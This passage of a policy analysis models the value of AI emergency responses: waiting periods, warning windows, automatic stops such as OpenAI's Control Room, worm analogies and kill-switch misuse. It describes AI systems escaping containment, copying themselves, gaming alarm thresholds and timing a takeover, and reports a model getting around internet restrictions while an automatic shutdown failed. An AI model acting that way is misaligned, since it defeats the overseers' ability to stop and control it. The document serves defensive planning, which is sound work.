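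*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated how much time these steps would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately estimated how much time the waiting periods would gain, using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model.

| Step | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
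| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | AI that can replace human AI researchers | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can replace human AI researchers | About 2 months | Lifland |
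| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The six-week delay gains so little time because it happens only once, and staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and train existing models further in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model's estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but even double that would be far less than six weeks.

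A waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays add up. Suppose each model doubles the speed of research, and the company has to keep using the old model for 14 days after training a new one. In those 14 days it does half the research it could have done, so it loses seven days. After two models it is 14 days behind, and after four it is 28 days behind. These figures are invented, but this accumulation probably explains most of the difference between the estimates for the 14-day wait. Superintelligence comes after the other two milestones, so the company has gone through more waits by then.

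The same reasoning suggests that critics can overestimate what a wait would achieve. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models remain. Six such waits would delay research by 84 days if it stopped completely each time, but by only 42 if it continued at half speed. Gould and Bostock likewise attribute their low figures to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

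The estimates of 4 weeks and 37 days therefore don't conflict, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so if that is wrong, both will be wrong. Lifland also stresses that the figures are medians of wide distributions. The longer waits assume a start in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

### Why a later takeoff may not give responders longer

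A government can't count these delays as days saved in the formula, because only a delay that falls between the warning and the point of no return lengthens the window.

In the invented timeline, the window lasted 24 days of a year-long takeoff. If a 14-day wait delayed the whole takeoff by four weeks, spread evenly across the year, the window would grow by less than two days. With windows of 7 to 60 days and a 30-day response, two extra days are worth about $128 million a year, the same as shortening the response by two days.

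Even this gain depends on why the window closes. Slower research keeps it open longer if the threat is that the company's next model could overcome any response. But if the window is closing because an escaped AI system is copying itself onto more and more machines, a rule about what the company does with its new models won't slow the copying.

Some kinds of delay could shorten the window. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) warns that postponing training creates an algorithmic overhang, in which researchers keep finding better methods and can apply them all at once when training resumes. If progress then ran twice as fast, the 24-day window would shrink to 12 days, and the 20-day response would fail too. annawang therefore proposes a waiting period that lets training continue and blocks only internal use of the new model. An auditor could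 allow early use of a particular model to deal with an incident, because responders might otherwise have to fight an escaped AI system with an older model while a better one sat unused.

Delay can still reduce risk if people use it for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Slowing capability research gives safety research more time before each advance, but it also keeps the company at each level of danger for longer. In one version, where full-speed development had a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cut that chance to 14%. The best rule that also slowed capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These results hold only for the budget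 and rules Gan tested, but they suggest the extra safety work can matter more than the delay.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the choice to that of a heart patient who can have a risky operation now or wait while the daily risk of a fatal attack adds up. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon will soon be available, but not if nothing will improve. The paper often favours a brief pause just before full deployment, when people can study the actual system, but warns that badly run pauses can do harm.

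Much longer delays would need much stronger measures. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of companies' computing from January 2027 would postpone the intelligence explosion by roughly a year. According to elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, such a limit slows research immediately, while a waiting period does more over the longer term. They would ideally combine the two. Larsen and Dean doubt that one year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to put lasting controls in place.

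Delaying takeoff by a year could also make slow preparations useful. If takeoff would otherwise begin in late 2027, the 18-month project started in December 2026 would finish about six months too late. With a year's delay, it would be ready about six months early, even if the window were no longer than before. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, which postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, would make almost no difference to that project, though it might allow time to finish an agreement that needed only a signature.

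## If the decisive phase lasts only hours

The $100 million package is worthless in an emergency whose window lasts only hours, because even a 20-day response comes too late. A sceptic could argue that if takeovers are likely to be this fast, preparing to respond at all is a waste of money.

### The argument that preparation is useless

People act slowly even when they control the machines. In July 2026, OpenAI took about four days after an alert to halt the main family of models behind the Hugging Face break-in. In a takeoff whose decisive phase lasts only hours, the whole response would have to fit within them.

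A response that arrived in time might not help much either. An AI system that could win within hours might have disabled the main defences before the decisive phase began, which would lower *q*, the chance that a timely response works.

The model supports much of this argument. Suppose the first usable warning comes only when the decisive phase begins, and every window lasts between 1 and 24 hours, with the same probability for every doubling. For a response time *R* of between 1 and 24 hours, the chance of arriving in time is:

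P(*W* > *R*) = ln(24 / *R*) / ln(24)

The table shows the value of cutting a 30-day response to each length. The last column assumes that a timely response works only a tenth as often as in the baseline, so *q* × *a* is 0.04 instead of 0.4. All other inputs are unchanged and still illustrative.

| New response time | Chance of arriving in time | Value per year | Value per year if responses work a tenth as often |
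|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 12 hours | 22% | $872 million | $87 million |
| 6 hours | 44% | $1.7 billion | $174 million |
| 3 hours | 65% | $2.6 billion | $262 million |
| 1 hour or less | 100% | $4 billion | $400 million |

In this case, the first 29 days saved are worth nothing, so a government that cut its response time to five days would gain no benefit. A measure that costs $100 million a year must cut the response time to about 22 hours to pay for itself, or to about 11 hours if responses work a tenth as often. If the decisive phase is equally likely to last any length of time from 1 to 24 hours, those figures become about 23 and 18 hours.

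Software has already spread faster than people could respond once. On January 25, 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) called Slammer infected more than 90% of the internet's vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). The worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Their technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), puts the initial doubling time at 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes.

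Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved congested networks but did nothing to limit the infection, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Slammer carried no code meant to do damage, but the traffic it generated led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines.

Slammer is good evidence of how fast software can spread, but weaker evidence of how fast it could take irreversible control, because owners could still clean their infected machines afterwards. An AI system would have to do much more than infect 75,000 computers to become impossible to stop, and some of that work might take longer than ten minutes.

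Gruetzemacher sets apart the scenarios in which people can't regain control at all, and the sceptic is right about those. In the model, *q* is zero for them, so a one-second response is worth no more than a one-month response. But some fast takeovers may be stoppable, and a government has several ways to improve its chances against them.

### Stops that wait for no meeting

Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer that only automatic defences could limit such a fast worm. American stock exchanges already halt trading automatically. For most of the trading day, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops nationwide for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

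These halts took effect on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On March 16, the index crossed the 7% line one second after the market opened, too soon for a committee to have made the decision. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges produced the report with advice from trading firms, so the industry was judging its own rules. According to Investment Executive, the exchanges' trade association also found that prices stabilized, but that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened. A wider gap makes trading more expensive.

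An AI emergency stop would be harder to automate than a trading halt. Everyone accepts the same share index, a mistaken halt interrupts trading for 15 minutes, and the index doesn't adapt to avoid the trigger. An AI system, however, might learn what sets off the alarm and stay just below the threshold.

This is roughly why Gruetzemacher mostly recommends automatic circuit-breakers only for accidental loss of control. If many AI systems are setting one another off, disconnecting them ends the problem, and people can investigate before reconnecting them. Disconnecting may not stop a system that works around each obstacle, so the response to AI systems that resist escalates in steps. More senior officials would approve the harsher steps, and each step would stay in force until people had verified that the threat was gone.

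But escalation takes time. Suppose officials first isolate particular machines, then shut down networks, and finally cut the power, spending four hours on each step. If only the last step works, the response takes effect after 12 hours, in time for 22% of the windows in the example. Escalation, which Gruetzemacher recommends for the most dangerous systems, would therefore usually be too slow for the fastest ones.

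Gruetzemacher partly allows for this. If loss of control has already damaged people's ability to respond, automatic stops with extreme thresholds might be useful even against an AI system that resists. Power and network operators might also need standing instructions to shut down if they can't reach anyone in charge.

Some automatic stops against AI systems that resist need far less drastic measures, because they act before the system has left its developer's computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI built for its research models. It tracks the jobs running these models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped, and the next time that job requests output, the software that runs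 the model checks its permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The 35 seconds start once a person or the monitoring system has decided to stop the job, so they exclude the time spent detecting the problem and making that decision. OpenAI gave targets for those steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

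If each step took as long as these targets allow, the model would stop an hour and 35 seconds after its behaviour first attracted attention. Control Room would account for about 1% of that time, so making it instant would help very little. The response time, which starts at the alert, would be about half an hour. That would be fast enough for every window in the example, provided the model was still running only on OpenAI's computers.

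Some stops can skip the half-hour check. OpenAI's system automatically halts a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A research model whose job is supposed to run offline has no legitimate reason to be on the internet, so this trigger needs less judgement than most.

An automatic stop also has to work when the alert comes. On September 20, 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its research models got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model ran for another two and a half hours before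 someone stopped it by hand.

One failure isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, but it shows why an automatic stop needs a manual backup. A response that took two and a half hours would still be in time for about 71% of the windows in the example. Control Room deals with a related problem by refusing all requests for output if it fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. Gruetzemacher recommends the same principle for circuit-breakers, so that damage to the mechanism disconnects the AI system.

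Regular tests can also find faults before an emergency. American exchanges can test their trading halts four times a year and must take part in at least two of the tests. While preparing for one in 2019, they discovered they had different plans for reopening after a halt that lasted the rest of the day, and they later agreed on a single procedure. AI developers will probably need to test how they restart in a similar way, since a company that doesn't know how to restart safely may be reluctant to stop.

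### Speed is not enough if the stop has gaps

An instant stop can fail if it doesn't cover every route the AI system might use. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated defences against a worm like Code Red, which infected almost 360,000 computers in 2001. They wanted to know how quickly defenders would have to react to keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours.

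Blocking the addresses of infected machines worked if defenders reacted within 20 minutes. Blocking the worm's code allowed them up to two hours, because one description of the code was enough to stop every copy. Against a worm that searched for new machines 100 times as fast, blocking the code required a reaction within two minutes. These limits include the time needed to detect the worm.

The simulations at first assumed that every network took part. When only the 100 largest internet providers took part, they could block 99.7% of the paths between networks. But a worm searching ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines through the remaining 0.3% of paths, even if the providers reacted in under a second.

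An AI system could get past an emergency stop in a similar way. Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company handles its public services separately. If a model copied itself to somebody else's computers, the copy could run without OpenAI's permission. A worm that rewrote its own code could also defeat a filter that matched a fixed description, and a capable AI system could presumably do the same.

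A government that can already stop most of the relevant computers within one minute should therefore spend its next dollar on covering the rest rather than on reducing the stopping time to one second. In the model, better coverage raises *q*. The value of an automatic stop would rise from $400 million to $800 million a year if better coverage doubled the chance that a timely stop works, raising *q* × *a* from 0.04 to 0.08. A faster stop would add no value, because every window in the example lasts at least an hour.

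### Acting before the decisive phase

In the invented timeline of a year-long takeoff, the decisive phase lasted only six hours, but the window lasted 24 days because the warning came early. Even if every takeover ends with a decisive phase of a few hours, the package still covers its cost as long as at least 13% of takeovers give a usable warning 7 to 60 days before the last chance to act.

Escalating in steps is also more practical with this much time, because officials could check the evidence between steps instead of deciding within an hour whether to shut down a national network.

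But people often fail to use early warnings. A researcher discovered the flaw about six months before the Slammer worm exploited it, and Microsoft had released a patch, but at least 75,000 machines still didn't have it. Moore and colleagues note that even after Code Red had begun spreading, most owners took 16 days to patch their machines, and thousands still hadn't done so six weeks later.

Those owners would have had to treat one flaw among many as urgent before anyone had exploited it. Responders to AI emergencies will have the same problem with early warnings, most of which will probably come to nothing. If they agreed on a small first step for each type of warning, such as cutting one model's access to outside networks, they could act without being certain.

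### Making the decisive phase last longer

The government can also try to lengthen the decisive phase. An AI system can move only as fast as it can take control of the infrastructure it depends on. Making some of that infrastructure harder to take over would leave more time to respond after the warning.

Gruetzemacher sees resilience built beforehand as the answer to scenarios in which people can't regain control, because it might make regaining control possible, though with heavy losses. Gruetzemacher's examples include robots whose hardware requires cryptographic authorization for every command, and physical controls that let people quickly shut down energy infrastructure. People wouldn't have to outwit the AI system if it could take over only by breaking a physical or mathematical limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

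This approach draws on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, a research organization. They propose security measures that would force a superintelligent system to rely on methods that are more likely to fail or attract attention, such as persuading people to help it. If the measures worked, they would lengthen the window and improve the chance of an earlier warning.

Limits on speed can work too. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to restrict how quickly each computer can contact machines it hasn't contacted before. If every computer had such a limit, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly with little disruption to ordinary users. Slammer might then have taken 100 minutes to spread instead of ten, and the filters that operators set up within an hour might have protected some machines. The worm would still have grown exponentially, so the limit would only have given another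 defence more time to work.

In the model, doubling the length of every window has the same effect as halving the response time. If the windows lasted from 2 to 48 hours instead of 1 to 24, a 12-hour response would arrive in time in 44% of cases instead of 22%. With *q* × *a* at 0.04, that would be worth about $87 million a year.

Doubling the windows would not help a government that takes 30 days to respond, though. Its longest window would grow from one day to two, and the windows would have to be 30 times as long before it could respond within even the longest. Measures that slow an AI system are therefore worth more to a government that can already respond within hours.

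### If only some takeovers are this fast

Nobody knows whether takeovers will happen that fast, and a slower measure loses value only in proportion to the probability that they will.

Suppose the government first ignores hours-long windows and puts the chance of a window lasting 7 to 60 days at 57%, and one to five years at 43%. Cutting the response from 30 days to 20 is then worth about $431 million a year. If the government then accepts a 30% chance that the window lasts only hours, and reduces the other two chances in proportion, the value falls by 30%, to $302 million. The package would still cover its $100 million cost unless the chance of an hours-long window exceeded about 77%. Cutting a response from five days to two would gain nothing in any of these cases, because two days is still too slow for a window of hours and five days is already fast enough for a window of at least a week.

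A sceptic might answer that an AI system would choose a fast takeover. If it knew the government needed 20 days to respond, it could wait until it was able to finish in 19. The chance of a short window would then depend on the government's preparations, and a faster response might gain less than the model predicts.

Waiting is also risky for the AI system, because people might discover its plans or replace it with a newer model that has different goals. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take significant risks, so it might act before it is ready to win within hours. Defences are therefore useful whether they force the system to wait or to attempt a slower takeover.

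### What false alarms cost

A stop that acts without a meeting will sometimes act without a reason. Suppose an automatic stop is worth $400 million a year, as in the last row of the table, and costs $100 million a year to keep. If each false trigger costs $50 million in lost work, the yearly gain is:

$400 million − $100 million − $50 million × number of false triggers

The stop breaks even at six false triggers a year. A real emergency has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, so that is 6,000 false stops for every real one. The model's break-even rate is this high because the possible loss is $10 trillion, but the staff probably wouldn't tolerate that many false stops. They might start overriding the stop or switch it off, and then it wouldn't work in a real emergency.

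The $400 million estimate also depends on every emergency having an hours-long window. If only 30% do, and an automatic stop doesn't help in the others, the stop is worth $120 million. That would cover the cost of only one false trigger every two and a half years. The stop would probably also help when the window was longer, so the acceptable rate of false triggers may be higher.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends mainly on what the stop shuts down. The table is again for a stop worth $400 million a year.

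| Cost of each false stop | Most false stops before the measure loses money |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 60 a year |
| $50 million | 6 a year |
| $500 million | One every 20 months |
| $5 billion | One every 17 years |

Pausing one company's research jobs might cost a few million dollars, but disconnecting a country's networks could easily cost billions. Blocking the Slammer worm caused unusually little disruption because few other programs needed the channel it used. Moore and colleagues warn that if Slammer had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself.

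Exchanges keep trading halts rare by setting the thresholds high. They adopted the first rules in 1988, after the previous year's crash. The halts took effect only once before 2020, on October 27, 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, and then four times in March 2020. That makes five in about 32 years. The MWCB Working Group rejected a proposal to lower the first threshold from 7% to 5% because triggers set too low had caused the industry trouble before.

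An automatic stop that misfired only about once every six and a half years would still lose money if each false alarm cost $5 billion. This supports Gruetzemacher's view that circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for the harshest measures, such as shutting off power, because a false alarm would do so much damage. People should normally make those decisions, even though they may act too late.

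Sometimes a short check is worth the delay. Suppose an automatic stop that takes effect within an hour is worth $400 million a year, but the stop and its eight false triggers cost $500 million a year, so the government loses $100 million. If staff spent one more hour checking each alert, they might cut the false triggers to two a year. The two-hour response would be worth only $313 million, but costs would fall to $200 million, so the government would gain $113 million a year.

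OpenAI makes a similar compromise by telling staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. This gives them time to prevent an unnecessary stop but limits how long uncertainty can delay a necessary one. In the example, half an hour of checking does no harm because every window lasts at least an hour. Against something as fast as the Slammer worm, the check would take three times as long as the worm took to spread.

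The monitoring behind the alerts also costs money. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. A company that spent $1 billion a year on that output would therefore pay roughly $200 million to monitor it, not counting the cost of false alarms.

### When people misuse the power to stop

A government can authorize a shutdown faster if it decides in advance who may order one. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, then in a congressional committee, would let the US homeland security secretary order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents. Giving one official this power could avoid days of negotiation.

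The same official could use it to punish a company for criticizing the government, or to help one of its competitors. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone misuses the stopping power and does $10 billion of harm. That risk lowers the power's value by $100 million a year, so the stop in the example would be worth having with at most four false triggers a year instead of six. If the chance of misuse is 3%, even one false trigger a year would make it not worth having.

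Outsiders might also exploit the automatic stop. Anyone who knew what triggered it could set it off repeatedly until staff learned to ignore it. Because Control Room refuses all requests when it fails, someone who disabled it could halt OpenAI's frontier research. Halting the research is probably better than letting the models run unsupervised, but it makes Control Room a tempting target.

The worst possibility is that an AI system takes over the automatic stop and uses it to shut down the computers needed to defend against it. With *q* × *a* at 0.04, the stop lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by only one in 25,000. If building it created a new risk of the same size, the government would pay $100 million a year for no overall reduction in risk.

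Trading halts offer little opportunity for political misuse because the rules leave officials almost nothing to decide. The thresholds are public, each of the two 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and trading then resumes. Lawmakers can't yet write such an exact trigger for AI because there is no single measure of danger comparable to the share index, but they can limit how long an order lasts. For example, an order to shut down a model could take effect immediately and expire after 72 hours unless a court renewed it. The court would review the order after the shutdown, so its review wouldn't delay the response.

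An order that expired too soon could let a contained AI system restart. The court would have to examine technical evidence and rule within three days, so the government would need to keep judges and independent experts on call as well as engineers.
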